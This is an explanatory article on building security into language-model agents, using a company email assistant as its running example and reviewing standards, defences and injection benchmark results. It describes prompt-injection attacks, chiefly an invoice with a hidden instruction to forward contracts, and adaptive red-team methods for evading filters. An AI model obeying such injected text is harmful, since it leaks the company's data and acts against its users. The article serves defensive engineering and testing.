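# Security by design for language models: integrity, confidentiality and transparency as engineering goals

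## What does security by design mean for a language model system?

Security by design means deciding, before building a system, what an attacker must never be able to do with it, and then building it so that those limits hold even when part of the system fails. The idea comes from the shared military and university computers of the early 1970s. It has returned because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, files and payment services. These models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue any text they receive. Unlike conventional mail software, a language model behaves differently depending on what a message says, so a stranger can change its behaviour by writing to it.

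Three goals guide the design. Integrity means that nobody alters or steers the system's data, instructions, actions or weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) without authorization. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Transparency means that outsiders can learn how the system works and check its makers' claims.

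### The parts of the system and the agent's loop

A model on its own only turns text into more text. A language model system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, surrounding software and hardware. A tool is a function outside the model, such as sending an email, that the model can ask the system to run. An agent is a language model system that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps, and it does so in a loop:

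1. The surrounding software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output: the operator's standing instructions, a description of the tools, and the user's request.
2. The model writes either an answer for the user or a request to run a tool, with the details filled in.
3. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool. The model never touches the mail server itself.
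4. The software adds the tool's result to the context and calls the model again.

The agent's plan is text that the model writes in the second step, and anything in the context can influence it. In the third step, the system carries out that plan in the world. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides this circuit into eight layers that run from source data to action and back to new data. It separates access control, which determines what data an agent may reach, from action control, which determines at the moment of action what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. These are the paper's own terms, but the distinction is useful. Treating the process as a loop is also useful, because a message that an agent sends today sits in the mailbox that it searches tomorrow.

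### An email and calendar assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming mail, much of it from strangers, searches internal files, keeps the calendar and can send messages in an employee's name. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, consider nearly the same setting. They assume that the user is honest and that the attacker controls outside services or tools whose replies the agent reads. A company cannot assume that all its users are honest, since an employee might ask the assistant for the salary file. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, considered this kind of intruder, an otherwise legitimate user, the biggest complication of shared computers.

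| Worth protecting | What an attacker could do | Who is in a position to try |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, files, calendar entries | Read them, or get the assistant to send them out | A stranger who writes in; a colleague with no right to the file |
| The power to send mail and move meetings | Commit fraud in an employee's name | A stranger; a criminal using a supplier's account |
| Standing instructions and tool passwords | Study the defences; log in directly | Any user; a dishonest tool provider |
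| Model weights | Copy them, or plant hidden behaviour in them | An insider at the developer; the owner of the rented machine; a supplier of training data |
| The log of the assistant's actions | Erase the traces | An insider |

A language model system can fail without being attacked. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, draw the pipeline from training data to answer as a diagram of arrows and ask which arrow an attacker has corrupted. If there is none, they class the failure as a safety problem, not a security problem. By this test, an assistant that books the wrong room because it misread a date has a safety problem, while one that does so because it followed an instruction in a stranger's email has a security problem.

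That second case is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the context to make the model depart from what its user or operator wants. The generative AI volume of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes direct injection, where attackers type the text into the system themselves, from indirect injection, where they leave it in material that the system is likely to retrieve. In the assistant's case, an attacker could send an invoice that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to forward the three latest contracts to a certain address. The attacker would not have to break into any system. Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to an old problem. Computers keep program code and data in the same memory, and a similar mixture exposed web pages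 to injection attacks. The boundary is even less clear in an agent, because ordinary text drives its planning.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability, restated

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder followed other security specialists in sorting violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. These violate confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. All three properties then concerned stored information and the people who asked for it, and each needs restating for a system that generates text.

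Confidentiality used to depend on who opens which file. In the assistant's case, the employee is allowed to open the salary file, so every check passes when the assistant opens it for her. The breach comes two steps later, when a reply to a recruiter contains a figure from the file, perhaps rounded or in a paraphrase that shares no phrase with the original. A workable definition therefore has to cover where information goes after a permitted reading. Saltzer and Schroeder called such control "putting strings on information" and found few computers that provided it. One of them, the ADEPT system, marked each output with the highest secrecy level among its inputs. A model's weights can also hold passages of its training text, which generation may leak, and NIST points out that a model may correctly infer sensitive facts about a person from scattered sources even though nobody disclosed them.

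The old definition of integrity also fails to cover the hidden line in the invoice, because anyone may write to the company and the line alters nothing its sender had no right to alter. But it lets the sender influence what the assistant does next, so integrity has to exclude unauthorised steering as well as unauthorised change. Villa and colleagues apply integrity to input data, model and output. They also treat an incorrect or unreliable answer as an integrity failure. This widens the term considerably, since vouching for a system's integrity would then require vouching for the truth of its answers.

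On availability, Saltzer and Schroeder's examples of denial of use range from a system crash to a bullet fired into the computer. An attacker can deny use of the assistant while every machine runs normally, by sending a message that makes the model refuse to summarise the rest of the inbox or keeps it looping until the day's budget is used up. Overly restrictive defences also deny use. Zhang and colleagues recall Robert Morris's rules for computer security, which are not to own a computer, power it on or use it. They therefore measure both the success rate of attacks and the defended system's utility, meaning the share of legitimate tasks it completes.

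### Two senses of "information integrity"

NIST uses the word "integrity" in two senses. In information security, it has its engineering sense, a property of code, training data and weights that NIST lists alongside their confidentiality and the availability of the system. "Information integrity" is a wider idea, taken from a 2022 White House research roadmap. Information has high integrity in this sense if people can trust it because it separates fact from opinion and inference, makes uncertainty clear, links to its original source and has a clear chain of custody.

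A system can have integrity in the security engineer's sense but not in the wider sense, or the reverse. Suppose a supplier's email falsely announces a price rise, and the assistant stores and summarises it exactly as it arrived. A security engineer would find nothing wrong, but the information is poor, so integrity in the wider sense fails. It also fails, without any attacker, if the assistant reports a meeting that nobody proposed, which NIST calls confabulation. But if an injected line makes the assistant mention a competitor's genuine discount in every summary, an outsider has steered the system and violated integrity in the security engineer's sense, even though each statement is true.

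The two senses overlap in provenance, a record of where data, weights or an answer came from and what was done to them. With such a record, the engineer can show that nobody altered the supplier's email, and the employee can see who made the claim before deciding whether to believe it. Neither of them can use the record to establish whether the price has gone up.

### Why transparency is a further goal

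The three classical security goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, protect against things an attacker does, which are releasing information, modifying it and denying its use. Transparency is not among them because a system's owner, rather than an attacker, keeps other people from seeing how it works. The assistant could withstand every attack without staff, customers or regulators being able to tell, and it could also be fully documented and still fall to the first hostile email. NIST accordingly lists "Accountable and Transparent" and "Secure and Resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

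The older literature does connect them. Open design, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, is the principle that a mechanism should depend on the secrecy of keys or passwords and never on attackers' ignorance of how it works, so that many reviewers can examine it and a sceptical user can check that it is adequate. The company could publish its rule on outgoing mail, and the program that applies the rule, while keeping the mail password secret. Transparency goes further than open design because it also covers the data behind the model, test results, and evidence that the system now running is the one described in the documents.

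### Built in or patched on

The classic case against adding security late is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that one of those people was malicious. He found that the designers of existing systems had planned only for accidents, and wrote of such a system that "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit." When controls are added one at a time, he reasoned, nobody can tell whether every place that needs a check has one. Teams that attack a system on its owner's behalf can reveal flaws, and every such team he knew of had got in. But if a team finds no flaws, the system's security is still unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why three years later. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove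 that a system meets it, one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated.

Developers of a patched assistant filter known malicious phrases and add another after each incident. In an assistant with security built in, no text can reach an outside address without passing a check, so the protection holds even against wording that nobody has seen before. This design makes the assistant less flexible, and it helps little with systems already in service, for which Anderson's own plan included interim repairs. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute rules either. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

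The check needs a security policy, an explicit rule stating which actions and movements of information the system allows. For instance, the policy might let the assistant write to an address outside the company only after the employee has approved both the recipient and the text. A reference monitor compares every requested action with the policy before the system carries it out. In the assistant, it would be a small program between the model and the mail server. The concept entered general use through Anderson's report, which requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

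Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the second requirement as complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also requires designers to be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. So the system checks the assistant's tenth message in the same way as its first. It also checks calendar invitations, because an invitation's description field can carry a contract clause out of the company just as an email can.

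The size requirement leads to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. With a monitor in place, the assistant's trusted base comprises the monitor, the screen on which the employee approves a message, and the operating system and hardware beneath them, but not the model. If the only protection is a sentence in the standing instructions that forbids forwarding contracts, the trusted base includes the model, and security depends on the model reading every email correctly. Anderson rejected a Honeywell operating system as a reference monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. A model with billions of weights is much further from meeting his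 standard, however well it behaves in tests.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage when a check fails or the policy has a gap. An assistant summarising the morning's mail, for example, can read the inbox but cannot send messages. AgentSandbox, a conceptual framework by Zhang and colleagues, takes this quite far by creating a fresh agent for each task, giving it the minimum of personal data and discarding it afterwards, so that an injected instruction does not persist beyond the task. The minimum is hard to determine because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts, and Zhang and colleagues judge that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate. They propose a policy that adjusts itself from experience. Because this moves part of the security decision back into a learned component, they add a fixed rule-based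 filter as a backup.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege among the staples of the profession but found that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor for an agent depends most on those last two principles.

### Secrecy models, integrity models and a slogan

Two formal models from the 1970s expressed security policies mathematically. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrecy by giving every document and running program a level and forbidding programs to read anything above their own. A second rule, listed in the US government's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* as the star property, lets a program write only to objects at its own level or higher, so that a program cleared for secrets cannot copy them into a public file. An assistant running at the level of the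 board minutes therefore could not write to a customer. Kenneth Biba reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity, so that a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. Under his strict version, an assistant with the power to change the calendar could not read a stranger's email. Both models would stop the invoice attack, but they would also stop much of the work the company bought the assistant to do. Controlled exceptions in later work on data labels are meant to reduce this conflict.

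In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries launched a public campaign under the phrase "secure by design", calling on software makers to take the burden of security off their customers and ship products with safe settings on by default. The label has since spread to things very different from what Anderson had in mind. Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia (2025), in *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm*, apply it to PromptShield, which compares a user's prompt with a stock of approved ones and either substitutes an expert-written version of the matching prompt or, if there is no match, refuses. They had a model classify 493 events from cloud logs as malicious or legitimate, attacked it by adding misleading rules to its instructions, and report precision and recall of about 94 percent with PromptShield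 in place. The expert-written prompt also gave the model detailed guidance on classifying the events, so the figure combines the effect of better instructions with that of any defence. The published algorithm also inspects only what the user types, so it would not check the line in the invoice, which reaches the assistant's model as the result of a tool.

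## What does building security in involve at each stage of development?

A reference monitor can enforce only the rules that people have written, and only on requests that pass through it. The company therefore makes most of its security decisions before the assistant reads any email. The UK government described this work in its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, a voluntary set of thirteen principles from January 2025, and commissioned a companion guide from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software firm Kainos. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers scenarios such as a business that builds a chatbot on a model it accesses through an outside provider. The email assistant resembles that chatbot but carries more risk because it can send messages.

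The code became the basis of a European standard. ETSI, a European standards body, first issued a technical specification in April 2025, with 72 trackable items under the thirteen principles (ETSI, 2025). The full standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), followed in December and covers a system from design to end of life. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI would class the company as both a developer, because it adapts a model into a system, and a system operator, because it runs the result.

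| Stage | Decision | Record | Costly to change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Which attackers and losses to plan for | Threat model, with accepted risks | Assumptions about whom to trust |
| Requirements | What the assistant may never do | Rules, with a test for each | The route that requests take to the tools |
| Data and model | Which model to use, which files to search | Inventory and supplier assessment | A search index built without access rights |
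| Fine-tuning | Whether company mail enters the weights | Dataset versions, sources, dates | Removing one person's mail from the weights |
| Adversarial testing | Attack budget and pass mark | Attacks, exact versions, results | A design flaw found just before launch |
| Deployment | Who gets which permissions | Settings and user guidance | Permissions that staff rely on |
| Monitoring | What to log and who reads it | Log of actions | Events that nobody logged |
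| Updating | Whether to accept a new version | Change log and repeated tests | Return to a version the supplier has withdrawn |
| Incident response | Who may switch the assistant off | Timeline and preserved evidence | Messages already sent |
| Disposal | What to delete and what to keep | Proof of deletion | Copies held by other companies |

### From threat model to testable rule

A threat model lists who might attack the assistant, what each of them can reach and what the company could lose. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some can only type prompts, while others control material the system may later retrieve, or can tamper with the model's files. An attacker can also move from one kind of access to another. For example, a stranger might send an attachment, wait for the assistant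 to retrieve it during a later task, and use the assistant's response to gain further access.

ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and to repeat the analysis whenever a new setting brings new risks. Its examples of attacks are data poisoning (planting malicious material in training data), model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). The examples omit prompt injection, although the standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. A company that used the examples as a checklist would overlook attacks like the invoice with the hidden instruction.

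Operators may weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, but ETSI warns that AI systems remain riskier than other systems even with controls. If a developer cannot remove a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users. For example, the supplier of the assistant's model might disclose that the model sometimes follows instructions in retrieved text. The company would then have to use controls outside the model to block the harmful action.

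The next task is to turn threats into requirements. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which no test can establish, since it is a negative requirement of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder described. The company can test narrower rules:

- The assistant sends a message outside the company only if the employee has approved that recipient and that exact text.
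- During a task that only summarises mail, the system refuses every request to send anything.
- A search returns only files that the employee who asked could open herself.

To test the approval rule, an engineer can replace the model with a small program written to break it. The program tries to send a message without approval, change the text after approval, add a hidden recipient and put the contract in a calendar invitation. If the monitor blocks every attempt, that result does not depend on how well any model reads email. The engineer still has to show that the tests cover every way to send information out of the system, which is much easier with two sending tools than with fifty.

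ETSI also requires that the system have only the permissions on other systems that its functions need. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the system doesn't use. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the assistant needs only text, a model that also reads pictures gives attackers another place to hide instructions.

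Some early choices are hard to reverse because other parts of the system come to depend on them. Natanzi and Tang advise designers to treat prompts as configuration that an attacker may recover, and to keep secrets out of them. A team that puts tool passwords in the system prompt will later have to rebuild how each tool logs in.

### Choosing and adapting the model

Most companies will rent or download a model, so they depend on a supplier whose work they can only partly inspect. ETSI requires them to assess the risks of outside components and to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator who picks a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share the reasons with users. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) for the components they release, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic.

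The choice of files matters as much as the choice of model. Natanzi and Tang point out that a user may retrieve documents she has no right to see even when the model itself is safe, and that a defence against memorised training text does not prevent this. The company should therefore include each file's access rights when it builds the search index. If it leaves them out, every employee's assistant can search the salary file, and the company will probably have to reprocess all its documents to correct the mistake.

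If the company also wants replies in its own style, it might consider fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here its old mail. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that the supplier trained into the model, so the company would have to repeat its safety tests. It can also leave confidential passages from the mail in the model's weights. The company can remove mail from a searchable store by deleting it and updating the index, but anything in the weights may stay there until someone trains a replacement model. Unless style matters a great deal, the searchable store is the better choice.

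If the company does fine-tune, ETSI requires it to keep non-public training data in a development environment separated from its other systems. For public data, developers must document where it came from and how they used it. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If they record each web page's address and when they collected it, they can later check whether a reported attack affected their dataset. They can't reliably reconstruct this record once the pages have changed.

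### Testing against an attacker who adapts

ETSI requires a security assessment before release and recommends independent testers, but it sets no pass mark, so the assessment's value depends largely on how the testers attack. If they replay a list of published injections, a filter may pass because its makers built it from the same list. Natanzi and Tang's "adaptive query adversary", who sends many queries and uses the responses to improve them, more closely resembles a criminal who wants the contracts.

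For the assistant, an adaptive test could go as follows:

1. The testers receive a full description of the defence, in keeping with the principle of open design.
2. They write attacks against that particular defence. If a filter looks for commands, they phrase the instruction as the minutes of a meeting.
3. They observe which attacks come closest, change them and try again until they have used up an agreed budget of attempts or working hours.
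4. They report the success rate of the strongest attack, together with the budget, because an average over weak attacks conceals the one that works.

Developers should report the system's utility, both with and without an attack under way, alongside the attack success rate, because a defence that stops an attack may also stop an employee's legitimate work.

Even a low failure rate can leave a system exposed to an attacker who tries many times. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 percent, a stranger who sends 300 malicious emails has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If 300 such attempts all fail in a test, the result only just rules out a 1 percent rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and it cannot rule out a rate of half a percent. An attacker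 who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. This is a reason to prefer rules that a monitor enforces every time over a model that usually behaves well.

Published research often falls short of more basic standards. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates they kept 72 papers whose method depended on a language model. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen judged each paper independently against written guidelines, then settled their differences in discussion. They looked for nine pitfalls:

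- training on internet data without checking it for poisoning;
- relying on labels that a model wrote and nobody verified;
- letting test data leak into training;
- training on text that other models generated;
- mistaking accidental patterns for real ability;
- cutting off inputs that exceed the model's context;
- using one fixed or inadequate prompt throughout;
- generalising from the models tested to others;
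- failing to identify the exact model.

Every paper had at least one pitfall, in full or in part. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered present or likely.

Every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls, but this is less serious than it sounds. Failure to identify the exact model was fully present in 73.6 percent of the papers and partly present in another 12.5 percent. This omission prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment, but it does not make the result false. About half of the papers used models for tasks such as finding bugs and did not study the models' own security. However, the nine pitfalls do not include failure to test against an adaptive attacker, so a paper could avoid them all and still overstate a defence.

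Evertz and colleagues also measured how much a model's exact version matters. They put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6 percent of attempts and another in 16.1 percent. They then tested quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision. In one distribution of Meta's CodeLlama, the rate rose from 18.2 percent for the full model to 69.5 percent for the most compressed copy. One compressed copy of Llama 2, however, resisted the attacks better than its original. These models are old, and their exact rates matter little now. But a company that installs a compressed copy to save money can't rely on tests of the full model.

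### Running, updating and retiring the assistant

At deployment, ETSI requires operators to tell users where their data goes, what the system's limits are and how it may fail. If the company relies on human approval as a safeguard, it must build technical support for the approval step. The approval screen should show the recipient and text from the actual tool request, not the model's description of the message, because a manipulated model could describe a harmless reply while requesting something else. The company can also start with a few staff and an assistant that only drafts, because adding a permission later is easier than withdrawing one.

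Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. An unread log helps with an investigation after the contracts have gone, but it does little to prevent the loss. The logs also contain private mail, so they need protection too.

NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent set of mathematical axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Continuous updating is sensible for a model because nobody can examine its behaviour completely. There is still a case for fixed limits around the model, because an engineer can test a short rule about outgoing mail far more thoroughly than the model that generates the request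 to send it.

An update can invalidate earlier test results. Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and the GPT-3.5 results show how much resistance to attack can vary between versions. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again, and it requires operators to tell users before updating a model. The company should keep its system on one exact version of the model, run all its tests on any replacement, and keep the old version available until the results are in. It should treat a rewritten standing instruction the same way, because changing a sentence can alter behaviour as much as changing the model.

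ETSI requires developers and operators to prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery. Suppose the log shows the assistant sending three contracts to a stranger. Staff would first use the monitor to withdraw its permission to send, and save the logs and the context before anyone restarts the system. They would then find the email that contained the instruction, look for copies in other mailboxes and remove anything it left in the assistant's stored memory. Finally, they would change any exposed passwords, notify the people affected and add the attack to the test collection, although none of these measures would recover the contracts.

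Guidance for such cases is still in preparation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It also plans voluntary principles for agents that exceed their intended task during training or evaluation. Participants at the workshop behind these plans warned that failures may unfold faster than people can respond. An automatic hourly message limit would at least slow the assistant until someone checks it.

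When the assistant is retired, ETSI requires the company to involve the people responsible for the data and to delete data and configuration securely. That includes the search index, stored memories and any fine-tuned weights. The company must also cancel the assistant's access to mailboxes and files, or an attacker could later use a forgotten password to get into them.

### Voluntary guidance and binding law

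The UK code is voluntary. ETSI gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026 to adopt its standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but a national standard does not bind companies unless a law or contract refers to it. Sotiropoulos does not explain how to verify that a company meets each provision. ETSI has a separate specification for these assessments, and a customer can ask a supplier for assessment results instead of accepting a general claim of compliance.

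NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and much of it is unfinished. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is final and adds AI-specific practices to NIST's general framework for secure software. But that framework is being revised, and *There's Still Time to Comment! Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* invited comments on a draft until January 30, 2026.

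A separate profile applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

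The NIST project most relevant to the email assistant may be a set of control overlays, which adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST proposes overlays for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. At the end of May 2026, the publication list of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) included a classification of attacks but no overlays. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft classification focused on agents, with comments due by December 18.

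Binding duties come mainly from the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the threats to address include data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 27 moved their start dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

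An ordinary email assistant is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The duties would then apply to the company even if it had built the assistant only for its own staff.

Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025, places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." They must test the model against attacks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company remains responsible for its own mail rules.

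The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, so it would apply to a vendor selling the assistant as a software product but generally not to a company that built one for internal use. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. Its main requirements, including secure design and security updates, apply from December 11, 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part.

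## Can the model itself be trusted to enforce the rules?

Without a reference monitor, the company's policy is only a passage in the assistant's standing instructions. The policy then holds only if the model can always distinguish those instructions from the text of a stranger's email.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The standing instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email are all part of that sequence. The surrounding software can identify where each part came from, but the model has to determine from the tokens themselves which parts to act on.

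Databases had a similar weakness. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a search command by pasting whatever a visitor types between two fixed pieces of SQL, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Prepared statements, also known as parameterised queries, solved this problem, which is called SQL injection. The site first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database fixes the command's structure. The site then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look up, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

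David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. A database handles commands and values differently, and a prepared statement enforces that difference, but a model processes all its input the same way, so there is no difference to enforce. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using a model for that task.

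Perfect separation would still leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, points out that false data can corrupt the details of a tool request even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the supplier's latest email, an attacker can divert it just by forging an email from the supplier with a different address.

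Strict separation would also prevent useful work. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is outside text full of instructions. A model that ignored all instructions in emails could not help an employee who says, "Do what Maria asks." Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that is summarising a software problem report, finds that the report depends on another, and decides to summarise both. They say this differs from prompt injection in who wrote the text that changed the task and in how far the task changed.

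### Attempts to build the boundary inside the model

The simplest attempt changes only the prompt. The software puts the email between tags or labels it as a tool's output, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat it as material to work on. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking data this way makes injection harder. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

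A second method changes the model's weights. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator ranks above the user and the user ranks above text that tools return. Training uses many examples of conflicting instructions and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked source. The trained model has a strong tendency to do this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

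SecAlign, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, targets injection more directly. The developers take a request and data that contains an injected instruction, then write two responses, one that carries out the request and one that carries out the injection. Fine-tuning on many such pairs makes the model more likely to give the first kind of response and less likely to give the second, but again doesn't rule the second out.

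Other researchers have changed the architecture. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Wu and colleagues' *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) adds a second list that labels the token as coming from the operator, the user or outside data. An attacker cannot forge this label by typing, because the software assigns it. But the model still learns from examples what to do with the label, so it may not always respond correctly.

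*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) claims a guarantee. The design gives every token a trust level, from the operator's instructions at the top to web pages at the bottom, and signs each label cryptographically so that an attacker cannot raise it. It then restricts attention, the step in which the model draws on some tokens while processing another. Gupta's theorem is that a token's internal state does not depend on any token with a lower trust level. For this to hold, the system must stop token *i* from drawing on token *j* whenever T(*i*) > T(*j*), where T is the trust level. The published formula instead blocks attention when T(*i*) < T(*j*). In terms of the 1970s models, the theorem expresses Biba's integrity rule, but the formula implements Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule.

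Correcting the formula would not help the assistant much. Its standing instructions come before the email in the context, and models of this type draw only on earlier tokens, so the email already cannot alter the model's internal representation of those instructions. The danger is that the email can influence what the model writes next, and a summary of the email has to draw on it. Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half on the unprotected model, and that responses took slightly more than twice as long. The prompts were a fixed set, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would hold up against an attacker who studies it.

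Attackers who adapt to the defence they face have defeated most published model-level defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to defeat such defences. Past results support this, including a decade of similar failures in image recognition, but nobody has proved it.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

A defence without a guarantee may still be adequate if it fails rarely enough. Developers now publish failure rates, and several of the most useful come from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them. It built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Participants in a competition looked for hidden text that would make agents leak data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude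 Opus 5 reports results for 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a set of 1,810.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
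| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 3.1% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with safeguards | Anthropic |
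| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a computer screen, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios; 1 with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, professional attackers | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios; 0 with safeguards | Anthropic |

The 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and the 8.5 percent for Astra come from different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was included in both, and attackers succeeded against it more often in the larger one, so the larger test may be harder. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

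OpenAI reports much higher scores from its internal tests. Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, and scored 99.99 percent on the instruction hierarchy. The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. A model may do better against an attacker used in its training, so the external figure is more informative for a buyer.

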